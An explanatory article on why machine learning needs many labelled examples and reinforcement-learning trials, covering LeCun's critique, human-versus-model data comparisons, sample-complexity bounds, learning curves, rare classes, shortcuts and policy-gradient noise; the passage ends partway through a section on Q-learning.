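# Why machine learning needs so many labels and trials, and how that limits its use in the real world

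## What sample efficiency means and how the gap is counted

Sample efficiency is how little data, or how few practice attempts, a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Machine learning, in which programs learn skills from examples instead of hand-written rules, is usually much less sample-efficient than people. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Engineers have given driving systems vastly more, yet as of late 2026 no car can drive itself everywhere a person can. This inefficiency matters less for a program that plays chess or writes code, which can easily make millions of attempts, than for a robot that handles glassware or a car in traffic, which can't.

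The usual wording of this complaint comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern image recognition and a former chief AI scientist at Meta. In *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) told summer school students that supervised learning "requires large numbers of labeled samples" and that reinforcement learning (RL) "requires insane amounts of trials". People and animals, by contrast, learn new tasks very quickly. Infants learn how the world behaves largely by watching it, with very little interaction at first.

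LeCun had argued earlier, in a talk that TechTalks covered in *Self-supervised learning* (2020), that the field's first challenge was to learn "with fewer samples or fewer trials". If we trained a car by trial and error on real roads, he said, "we would have to destroy many cars". In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (February 2022), he compared the teenager's 20 hours with millions or billions of pieces of labelled data and millions of RL trials in virtual environments. That June, his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed building AI around a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often given an action. A machine could then test most actions in the model instead of in the real world.

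Dawid and LeCun (2023) wrote in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that the need for labels and trials makes these systems "impractical for the real-world applications in the current form". Reinforcement learning suits games because a computer can play them repeatedly and in parallel. In the real world, each action takes time and resources, and a wrong action by a self-driving car can kill someone.

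In his 2024 lectures, LeCun repeated the complaint but softened one part of it. In January, he gave everyday examples, such as a ten-year-old who learns to clear the dinner table in one go (LeCun, 2024). In March, in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he repeated the claims about labels and trials. He added that self-supervised learning "works great", but that its generative form did so only for text and other data made of discrete symbols.

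By 2026 LeCun had left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models. AMI reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), so he now has a commercial as well as a scientific stake in the argument. "AI sucks," he said in a lecture at Brown that April (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*). In his slides, he asked why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear a table or learn to drive in 20 hours (LeCun, 2026, *World Models*). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes judging AI by how fast it acquires new skills instead of by a list of the skills it has.

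### Learning to sort fruit

Suppose a packing house wants a machine that sorts apples into ripe, unripe and rotten.

In supervised learning, a worker might photograph 10,000 apples and record the right answer for each photo, making each pair a labelled example. A neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, takes in a photo and produces a guess. The training program compares the guess with the worker's answer, shifts the weights slightly so that the same photo would yield a better guess, and moves on to the next photo. The method works, but it takes up the worker's time and provides few examples of rare cases. If one apple in a thousand has an unusual mould, the 10,000 photos contain about ten such apples.

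Self-supervised learning does not need the worker to label the pictures. A camera films the belt, the training program blanks out part of each picture, and the network learns to fill in the missing part. To do this well, it has to learn regularities such as how skin texture continues and what the edge of a bruise looks like. It doesn't learn the word "rotten" this way, but once it represents apples well, a few hundred labels may be enough to teach it the three names. Language models learn from text the same way, by predicting the next token (a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word). Developers call this broad first stage pretraining because they reuse its results for many later tasks.

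A machine can use reinforcement learning to control an arm that sorts apples into bins. Its policy is the rule that maps what its camera sees to how the arm moves, and a trial is one complete attempt to lift an apple and drop it in a bin. The machine earns a reward of one if the apple lands unbruised in the right bin and zero otherwise, and training strengthens the behaviour that came before a reward. At the start the arm mostly misses, so there is almost nothing to strengthen. LeCun estimates that a reward carries only a few bits of information, so even after a success the machine has little evidence of which of the arm's many small movements helped.

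Dawid and LeCun think a baby's learning most resembles self-supervised learning, with a little supervision from parents and a little trial and error. That is why LeCun treats self-supervised learning as the remedy for sample inefficiency and not as a third inefficient method.

### Samples and computation

Two learners can be compared by how many samples each needs to reach the same level of performance, p. If learner A needs N_A(p) samples and learner B needs N_B(p), then A is more sample-efficient by a factor of N_B(p) / N_A(p). This factor can change with p. For example, a fruit-sorting model might need 500 photos to match a new employee's 90% accuracy, but 50,000 to match an experienced employee.

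Compute efficiency is a separate measure of how little calculation a learner needs to reach p, whatever the amount of data. Suppose one sorter reaches 95% by going over 1,000 photos a hundred times, and another gets there by seeing 50,000 photos once each. The first is 50 times more sample-efficient, but it processes 100,000 images to the second's 50,000, so it is half as compute-efficient if each image takes the same amount of calculation. A company with plenty of photos would reasonably choose the second sorter to save calculation, but a hospital with only 1,000 scans of a rare disease would need one that can learn from that few examples.

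### What goes into the count

The driving example shows how much the size of the gap depends on what is counted. The teenager's 20 hours are a marginal count, meaning the new data a learner needs for one more skill given everything it has already learned. LeCun's *Learning From Observation* gives figures of hundreds of thousands of hours for imitation learning (training a system to copy recorded drivers) and millions of hours for RL. If the driving system started from nothing, its hours are a total count, meaning all the data it has ever learned from. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls this kind of comparison "apples-and-oranges", because the teenager also has a lifetime of earlier experience to draw on.

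If the human total includes every waking hour up to age 16, it comes to about 93,000 hours, at 16 hours a day. Against 500,000 hours of imitation learning, the human advantage then shrinks from a factor of 25,000 to about five. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, makes the same calculation for Waymo and Tesla and still finds a gap of three to four orders of magnitude. That implies the equivalent of 100 million hours of data or more, at least a hundred times LeCun's figure for imitation learning. The machine total is therefore very uncertain, and the exact ratio is unreliable.

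Another choice is whether to count labels or raw input. A sorter that has filmed two million apples and then needs only 200 labels takes little of the worker's time but uses a great many pictures. In March 2024 LeCun estimated that a language model had read 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying about ten bytes a second, has taken in 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the model.

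By November 2026, LeCun estimated that the child and the models took in about the same amount of data, roughly 100 terabytes (10¹⁴ bytes) each, as IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). His figure for the models had grown about fivefold, because their training text had reached 20 or 30 trillion tokens and he now allowed up to three bytes for each. His figure for the child had fallen about tenfold because he had cut his estimate for each nerve fibre to about one byte a second, the rate he used in a September 2026 keynote that appears in edited translation in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

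Sensory data is hard to count in any unit. Dwarkesh estimates that a person takes in a total of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens between birth and adulthood. LeCun's estimate of 100 terabytes by the age of four would be about 33 trillion tokens, at three bytes per token.

LeCun claims both that children learn from very little and that they have taken in as much data as the largest language models. These claims are compatible because the first is about the marginal count, for one new task, and the second is about the total count, over the child's life so far. On his account, a ten-year-old can learn to clear the table in one go because of the ten years of looking and handling that came first.

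Counting trials also requires deciding whether simulated attempts count. If the sorting arm practises ten million times in a simulator and then fifty times on real apples, it is very inefficient by total attempts, but the fifty real ones take only an afternoon. Simulation can replace scarce real trials with computation, provided the simulator is accurate enough. LeCun told TechTalks that this accuracy is very hard to achieve for driving, and that real life can't be sped up.

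### Words heard and tokens read

The most cited comparison now concerns language. Dwarkesh calculates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words from birth to adulthood. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he puts the gap at "close to a million fold". That factor corresponds to the top of his range. With 20 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 100,000. Three words make roughly four tokens, so the difference between the units is too small to matter here.

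This comparison uses totals for both the person and the model, which makes it fairer than the usual version of the driving comparison. It covers raw text and speech, hardly any of it labelled. It leaves out what the person saw or touched and the model's later training by reinforcement learning. It also counts human learning only from birth and leaves out evolution, a choice that critics dispute.

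The comparison also fails to hold performance fixed, which the definition of sample efficiency requires. A frontier model can discuss far more subjects, from case law to organic chemistry to Portuguese grammar, than an adult who has taken in 200 million words. Some of the trillions of extra words in its training produced that breadth. A proper test would measure how well a model does after reading only 200 million words, or how much text it needs to match an adult on the things that adults do well. The figure of 100,000 is how many times more text developers use, which is at best a rough guide to how much more a model needs for any one ability.

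### How the complaint has aged

In 2022 LeCun could fairly say that deployed systems relied mostly on supervised learning, with a few using RL and a growing number using self-supervised pretraining. The strongest models now learn mostly from unlabelled text. This is the self-supervised learning he had advocated, although he had hoped it would succeed with video. Some of his other judgements have held up less well. His 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics as weaknesses of language models, but two years later he acknowledged the models' success at the Olympiad.

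The need for labels and trials has moved to the later stages of training. After pretraining, developers pay specialists to show the model how to do particular jobs. By Dwarkesh's account, at least hundreds of experts for each skill write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes, and they even include people who convert old documents into polished Word files. Developers also use RL. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, the model attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Training then strengthens the better attempts. These trials depend on the expert examples, because there are no good attempts to strengthen until the model has been shown enough to succeed occasionally.

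So the marginal count is now more informative for these models. As Dwarkesh points out, an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, and a pretrained model has also learned a great deal already. He doubts that training has become much more efficient in recent years and credits most of the progress to more and better data. His evidence is indirect: the revenue of companies that sell expert data, and the fact that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He attributes that short lag to data being easier to copy than training tricks. This is plausible, but published research and staff who change employers could also shorten the lag.

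Offices use AI despite its poor sample efficiency. Dwarkesh explains that a developer pays for the inefficient training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, whereas each human apprentice has to learn from scratch. This makes economic sense as long as a task is common and attempts at it cost little to make and check.

In April 2026, LeCun asked why agentic systems, which carry out sequences of actions, still need either enormous numbers of examples to imitate or massive simulation. In the keynote that 雷峰网 translated, he added that such data helps only with the particular task it came from. This need for data is clearest in robotics. Dwarkesh notes that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not yet taught robots to do complex, open-ended work on their own.

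## Why supervised learning needs so many labelled examples

Supervised learning works by eliminating wrong rules. Before training, an apple sorter could end up following any of a huge number of rules, such as that brown patches mean rotten, that dark photos mean rotten, or that brown patches mean rotten except near the stem. Many of these rules give the same answer for the first two photos the worker labels. Each label eliminates only the rules that get that photo wrong, so training needs enough labels to eliminate nearly every bad rule, including those that fail only occasionally.

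### Counting the rules

Suppose a rule is wrong on 1% of apples. It matches one randomly chosen label with probability 0.99, and 1,000 labels with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.000043. Out of a million such rules, about 43 would match all 1,000 labels by luck. The training program can't distinguish these from a perfect rule, because they all fit every photo.

A classical bound gives a number of examples that is enough to avoid this. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, state and prove it in this form:

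m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here m is the number of labelled examples, H is the set of rules the learner can choose from, |H| is the number of rules in it, and ln is the natural logarithm. ε is the acceptable error rate on new cases, and δ is the acceptable chance that an unlucky sample leads to a rule with a higher error rate. The bound holds when some rule in H makes no errors, the learner picks a rule that fits all m examples, and the examples come independently from the same source as the new cases.

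A rule with an error rate above ε labels all m examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them labels every example correctly is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this probability to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

Suppose each rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, so there are 2^1000 possible rules and ln|H| is about 693. For an error rate of 1% (ε = 0.01) and a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05), ln(1/δ) is about 3, so m is about 696 / 0.01, or roughly 70,000 examples.

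Nearly all of these examples go towards choosing among the rules. Each extra bit doubles the number of rules and adds about 69 examples. Cutting the chance of failure from 5% to one in a million adds only about 1,100. But lowering the error rate to 0.1% raises the total to 700,000, because a rule that is wrong on one apple in a thousand usually fits every label until about the thousandth.

The learner needs even more examples if no rule is perfect, for instance because the worker mislabels some apples. It then can't discard a rule after one mistake and has to estimate how often each rule is wrong. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a version of the bound for this case, with 2ε² in place of ε. With the same 2^1000 rules, it takes about 3.5 million examples to guarantee that the true error rate is within one percentage point of the rate on the training examples.

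### Why networks need fewer examples than this

A network with 100 million weights of 32 bits each takes 3.2 billion bits to write down. If every setting of the weights counts as a separate rule, the bound for a perfect rule gives about 200 billion examples at 1% error. Real networks learn from far fewer. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) trained image classifiers with up to 121 million weights on at most 800,000 photos, 800 for each of 1,000 kinds of object. Those networks had error rates far above 1%, but even at 25% error the same calculation would require almost nine billion photos.

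One reason for the difference is that the bound is a worst-case guarantee. It holds for any source of examples and for a learner that picks arbitrarily among the surviving rules. Another is that many settings of the weights produce the same rule. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but none of the network's answers.

The most important reason is probably that training favours simple rules. Wilson compares this to fitting a curve with a formula that allows many bends but penalises each one. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line. In the mathematics, ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|, where P(h) is the probability assigned to rule h before any data arrive. A rule that compresses to K bits can have a prior probability of about 2^(−K), so the number of examples needed depends on the compressed size of the rule that training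 found and hardly at all on the number of weights.

This version can give useful guarantees for real networks. Wilson cites a proof that a network with millions of weights misclassifies at most 16.6% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of object and 50,000 training photos. The naive count would require over 100 million photos for the same guarantee, even for a network with only a million weights. But a million labels can guarantee 1% error only for a rule that can be compressed to about 14,000 bits, less than two kilobytes.

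The number of rules can even be infinite. Suppose an apple is ripe when its redness and softness both fall within certain ranges, so ripe apples fill a rectangle on a graph. There are infinitely many rectangles, but the four outermost ripe apples determine one that fits every label. By a theorem that Goldberg and colleagues give for such cases, about 3,300 labelled examples are enough for 1% error and a 5% chance of failure. Four would be enough if the worker knew in advance which apples to choose.

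Researchers disagree about how much a preference for simplicity explains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats counting rules as too crude for networks but keeps the principle that a shorter description of the learned rule gives a stronger guarantee. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that identifying such a preference is only a starting point, because every learning method must make restrictive assumptions, which suit some data better than others. Wilson also considers it an open question why larger networks seem to favour simple rules more strongly. The number of labels a network needs therefore depends on more than the network itself. In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) matched the conditions under which people and networks learned new image categories and found the two about equally data-efficient.

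### How error falls as labels accumulate

Since the theory gives only loose guarantees, engineers usually measure how many labels they need. They train on larger and larger samples and plot the error on fresh examples against sample size, which gives a learning curve. Over a wide range of sample sizes, the curve often follows a power law, with error roughly proportional to n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples and β measures how steeply the curve falls.

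To halve the error, n has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/β). The bound for a perfect rule has β = 1, so halving the error takes twice the data. The bound that allows for mistakes has β = 0.5, so it takes four times the data. The factor is about 7 at β = 0.35 and about 1,000 at β = 0.1. If an apple sorter with β = 0.35 makes 8% errors after 10,000 labels, it needs about 72,000 labels to reach 4%, half a million to reach 2% and almost four million to reach 1%.

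Hestness and colleagues made one of the first broad sets of such measurements, which took about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. They drew random samples from each training set, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best network size for each sample. The last column of the table is calculated from their exponents. Developers now also use scaling laws to balance model size against the amount of data.

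| Task, with the networks of 2017 | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photo | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Transcribing speech | 0.299 | 10 times as much |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 220 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 39,000 times as much |

The last row covers next-word prediction, which needs no human labels. Its "error" measures surprise, which can't reach zero because nobody can predict text perfectly, so halving it may be impossible with any amount of data.

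The power law also holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 photos of each kind of object, the image networks did little better than guessing. With enough data, mislabelled or truly ambiguous examples eventually keep the error from falling further. Within the middle range, better network designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. For a model that predicted text letter by letter, a better training method cut the error by about 5%, as much as about 70% more data would at that slope.

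These are old networks, and the evidence for an exact power law was weaker than it looked. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) found that most studies of deep networks had not tested power laws against other curves, and considered power laws only a good candidate. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) later compared straight lines, exponentials and power laws on chest X-ray classifiers, and power laws fitted best. A hospital could fit such a curve to as few as 20 positive cases of a disease and use it to forecast how many it would have to label to reach a chosen level of performance.

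The diminishing returns also appear at a much larger scale. *CODE-II*, a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), trained models on data from 1,000 to 1,050,000 patients. Performance rose sharply up to about 15,000 patients and more slowly after that.

Much of the recent theory attributes the power law to some patterns being common and most being rare. Suppose the k-th most common pattern occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−α), with α greater than 1. After n examples, the learner has typically seen the patterns with a frequency above about 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/α). The remaining error is the share of future cases whose patterns it hasn't seen, which is proportional to n^(−(α−1)/α). *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the same exponent and compares it with experiments. At α = 1.3, where rare patterns matter most, the predicted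 exponent was 0.231 and the measured one was 0.240. At α = 2.1, they were 0.524 and 0.550. Halving the error took about 18 times as much data in the first case and 3.5 times as much in the second.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted exponents for language from the text itself. In their account, more text lets a model use words further back, because the statistical link between two words weakens with distance and a weaker link takes more text to distinguish from chance. They measured how fast these links weaken and how much each extra word of context helps, and predicted exponents of 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Networks they trained on the same texts matched these predictions. The tests covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, so it isn't clear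 that the theory holds for frontier models.

The error can fall much faster than a power law, even exponentially, but *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) finds that this happens only under strong conditions. Either a clear gap must separate the classes, or someone must choose which examples to label instead of taking them at random.

### Rare classes

A learning curve averaged over all apples can hide much worse performance on unusual ones. To get 1,000 pictures of a mould that affects one apple in a thousand, the packing house has to pay for labels on about a million randomly chosen photos.

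Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how performance depends on the number of examples of each concept. They studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions from the web, so the captions serve as free but unreliable labels. They counted how often each of 4,029 concepts appeared in the training sets, then tested the models on those concepts. Each tenfold increase in a concept's examples raised performance on it by roughly the same number of percentage points. One model, trained on about 12 million captioned images, was right 26% of the time on concepts with one to ten examples, 32% with ten to a hundred, 46% with a hundred to a thousand, and 57% with one to ten thousand.

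More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training sets. The researchers built a test from 290 of the rarest, such as the wormsnake, and gave it to 40 models. All of them scored lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of mostly familiar objects. One model scored 58% on ImageNet and 21% on the new test, while the best model scored 83% and 72%.

Some of that gap probably has another cause, since snake species and aircraft models are hard to tell apart no matter how many photos there are. The main trend is more robust, as it persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training images that most resembled the tests. But the strongest model trained on 400 million images did about as well on concepts with no recorded examples (60%) as on those with one to ten (59%). Either the count had missed some examples or the model had learned enough from related concepts.

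Later studies extended the finding to combinations of objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that the frequency of individual objects predicts how well CLIP handles them in new combinations. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) used synthetic images of familiar objects in unusual combinations, and found a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy and how strongly the concepts were associated in the training data, with an accuracy gap of 18%. This dependence on which concepts appear together makes the problem worse, because there are far more possible combinations than individual concepts.

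Showing a model rare examples more often during training helps it learn them. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), a model trained this way beat a standard one on rare concepts after seeing half as many samples, and did almost as well on common ones. This makes better use of the rare examples a developer already has, but it can't supply missing ones.

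### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the training data for the wrong reason. If a worker photographs all the rotten apples in the evening and all the good ones in daylight, "dark photo means rotten" fits every label. Another 10,000 photos taken the same way would not eliminate the shortcut. Testing the model on photos held back from training would not reveal it, because the shortcut works on those photos too.

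*Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a problem in models that mark where a surgeon can safely cut while removing a gallbladder. The data were 2,627 labelled images from 289 operations at 136 institutions in 37 countries, and 2,473 of the images showed surgical tools. Surgeons mostly put their tools, and point their light, where it is safe to cut, so a model can find the safe zone by looking for the tool. This is dangerous if an inexperienced surgeon puts the tool in the wrong place. Collecting data from many hospitals didn't prevent the problem, because surgeons everywhere work in much the same way.

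To detect the shortcut, the researchers compared video frames in which the tool had moved but the background had hardly changed. They also simulated a change of lighting, and found that up to 5% of the pixels a model had marked as dangerous could flip to safe. They reduced both problems without new labels for the safe and dangerous zones. Pasting pictures of tools at random positions into the training images made the predictions more consistent by 4 percentage points on average and 9 in the worst cases. Brightening random areas reduced the maximum share of dangerous pixels that flipped from 5% to 1.5%. Consistent predictions can still be wrong, but the models marked the zones as accurately as before. However, somebody has to suspect a particular shortcut before they can remove it, and that is harder than removing it.

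Medical imaging has many other examples. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on features unrelated to the disease, and failed at new hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for specific shortcuts. In COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, image sharpness and contrast helped to predict the diagnosis. The other three, curated by medical professionals, did not have these shortcuts, so careful collection can prevent at least some of them.

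### New sites and new labels

Even a model that does not rely on shortcuts can fail at a new hospital. The bound covers only cases from the same source as the training examples, and a new hospital has different patients and machines. This difference between the training data and the data the model is used on is called distribution shift. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of images at its first hospital, all of them from an old type of machine that produces 1% of the images there. At a second hospital, where that type of machine produces 30% of the images, the model misclassifies 30%.

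More labels from the first hospital may not fix this. *QTcNet*, a model that estimates from an ECG how long the heart takes to contract and recover, learned from two collections, MIMIC and EDMS. Its developers had 60,150 recordings from EDMS and many more from MIMIC, so once they had used all the EDMS recordings, they could add only MIMIC data. As they added more, the model's error kept falling on MIMIC but improved on none of the other test sets, and its average error on recordings that experts had measured began to rise. They settled on 60,150 recordings from each collection and left out the rest of MIMIC.

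A hospital whose patients and machines resemble neither collection needs labels for its own recordings. It may need far fewer than the first developers did, because the model has already learned what an ECG looks like. But someone has to label recordings at each site, and again when the site replaces its machines.

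## Why reinforcement learning needs so many trials

Reinforcement learning needs only some way to score the results, so a worker doesn't have to supply the right answers. A camera that checks each bin for bruised apples could score the sorting arm's work all night with nobody present. But a score contains much less information than a right answer, so the arm has to make many attempts.

In each trial, the arm's camera takes a picture, which represents the current state, s. The policy, a neural network with weights θ, gives each possible action a a probability, π_θ(a|s). The training program draws an action at random according to these probabilities, and the arm carries it out. These steps repeat until the trial ends. The program then receives the reward and adjusts the weights so that actions from well-rewarded trials become more likely. The next trial uses the slightly changed policy.

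This loop needs many trials because early successes are rare, each result contains little information, the reward doesn't show which actions led to it, and every change to the policy makes earlier trials less useful.

### Finding the first success

Suppose the arm has to open a lock by pressing one of two buttons 20 times in the right order, and nothing happens until the last press. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible sequences, so random pressing opens the lock about once in a million attempts. Every attempt before the first success earns zero reward, so training has nothing to strengthen. Each press added to the sequence doubles the average number of attempts needed.

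Now suppose a light shows after each press whether it was right, and a wrong press ends the attempt. There are only two buttons, so each failure reveals the correct press at that point, and the arm fails at most 20 times before it opens the lock.

Theorists use such locks to show how badly simple exploration can perform. A common strategy is to usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that this works reasonably well when every action gets its own immediate reward. On a lock that gives a reward only at the end, the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

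A series of easier tasks can help almost as much as the light, though someone has to provide either one. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper mainly about finding the shapes of molecules, analyses a learner that masters a one-step lock, then a two-step lock, and so on up to T steps. With A possible actions at each step, random exploration then needs on the order of A × T³ samples. For 20 steps and two buttons, that is 16,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about a million for the full lock alone.

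### How much one result can teach

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a trial succeeds with probability p, its pass-or-fail result provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is one bit, when the policy succeeds half the time. If it almost always fails, one more failure is no surprise and teaches almost nothing. In supervised learning, a model that gave the right answer probability p and then sees that answer gains log₂(1/p) bits, which is more the less likely the answer seemed.

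| Chance of success | Bits from a pass-or-fail result | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10 |

When one trial in a thousand succeeds, the right answer provides almost 900 times as much information as the result of a trial. The gap is even larger for the lock, whose code contains 20 bits. A random attempt provides about 0.00002 bits, while the light provides a full bit with every press. Collecting the whole code through random attempts therefore takes about a million of them.

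In *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from his years at Facebook, LeCun estimated that a machine gets 10 to 10,000 bits of information per sample from supervised learning and millions from predicting the next frames of a video, compared with a few bits from a reward. He warned that the video bits are "unreliable". Many describe details, such as flickering shadows, that don't help a robot arm pick up apples. But a video of a failed grasp also shows how the apple slipped, which the arm couldn't learn from a reward of zero.

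In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University applied the argument to language models. He estimates that each token in pretraining provides at most 16 bits of information at first and about three for most of the run. In RL, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives a single bit, or a million on a task that would take a person an hour or two. Ord concludes that for these longest tasks, RL provides on the order of a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

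These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord acknowledges that they may not reflect how much it actually learns. Graders can also award partial marks, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Written feedback on what went wrong could contain many more.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies to Ord and to Dwarkesh, who made a similar calculation. It argues that RL provides few bits, but that those bits are relevant to the task. Most of the bits in pretraining concern wording that doesn't affect whether a task succeeds, whereas a reward is only about success. As evidence, the essay notes that RL often improves a language model noticeably within ten updates. It also reports that training a model to copy its own successful attempts, which gives feedback on every token, works less well than RL.

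The essay is explicitly speculative, and ten updates can still mean thousands of attempts. But it explains how a method that gets so little information per trial can produce large gains on particular tasks. Ord similarly argues that RL teaches narrow skills in great depth but does little to broaden a model's abilities. DeepMind's Atari agents, for example, became superhuman at individual video games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

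### Which actions earned the reward

A robot arm might make 200 small movements before an apple lands unbruised in the right bin, and perhaps only three of them affected the result. Researchers call the problem of identifying those three "credit assignment". The simplest methods make all 200 movements more likely in future and rely on many trials to average out the credit wrongly given to the rest.

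These methods use the policy gradient, the direction in which to shift the weights to raise the expected reward fastest. One trial gives the estimate

ĝ = r × Σ ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t), summed over t = 1 to H

Here r is the trial's reward and H is the number of actions in the trial. The term ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) is the direction that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t. The formula adds these directions for all the actions in the trial and multiplies the sum by the reward. If a movement has no effect on the reward, its contributions cancel out over many trials.

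Longer tasks make the estimate noisier, because each action adds a random term and the same reward multiplies all the terms. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the average squared length of each term is at most C, the variance of the estimate is at most C × H, where H is the number of actions. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also finds that the variance grows roughly linearly with H. When a task gives separate rewards that add up along the way, standard bounds on the variance grow with H³.

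Wei and colleagues also measured the noise scale, ν, which is the variance of the estimate divided by the squared length of its average. It is roughly the number of trials at which signal and noise are equally strong. For a simulated two-legged runner, ν rose from 144 with five actions per trial to 4,032 with 200. For a simulated pendulum it rose from 13 to 533. If the estimate is unbiased, B trials give a direction whose similarity to the true one is about

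1 / √(1 + ν/B)

where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation at all. With 64 trials, the similarity is about 0.55 for the runner's five-action task but only 0.125 for its 200-action task.

Noise can grow much faster than this when success is rare. For random pressing on the lock, ν equals 1/p − 1, or about a million, because only one estimate in a million differs from zero. The linear bound on ν doesn't apply here, since it assumes that the average gradient doesn't shrink as the task gets longer. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) distinguishes trying a good action from finding out that it is good. In its analysis, the number of trials needed to find out can grow exponentially with the number of steps remaining.

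One remedy is a critic, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from each state. If the prediction rises sharply after a movement, that movement probably helped, and training can strengthen it more than the others. But some of the critic's predictions are wrong, and more trials don't remove the errors they introduce into training.

Wei and colleagues tested this trade-off on language models that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. They compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a critic, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't. Over 200 updates, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512. PPO used 25,600 attempts, plus 16,000 to train the critic beforehand, while GRPO used 102,400. PPO also took about a quarter of GRPO's computing time. At 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods tied, but GRPO needed 18–29% less computation.

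The critic could see the tests that graded the work, which helped it, and each result comes from a single training run. But the same pattern appeared in the mathematics and control tasks. A critic is most useful when attempts are scarce, as they are for a physical robot.

### Why old trials lose their value

The policy gradient is an average over trials run with the current policy. Methods that depend on such fresh trials are called on-policy. Each update changes the policy, so the old trials no longer represent what it would do, and the program usually discards them after one or a few updates.

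In principle, the learner could keep trials from the old policy and weight each one by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. But this ratio is the product of the ratios for the individual actions, so small differences compound. If the new policy is 10% more likely to make each of 100 movements, the whole trial becomes 1.1^100 times as likely, or almost 14,000 times, and would far outweigh the others. PPO and GRPO limit the influence of such ratios, which keeps training stable but makes the estimate slightly wrong.

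Other methods can reuse old experience because they learn something that doesn't depend on the current policy. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each recorded step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The program uses it to move Q(s, a) closer to

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

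where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

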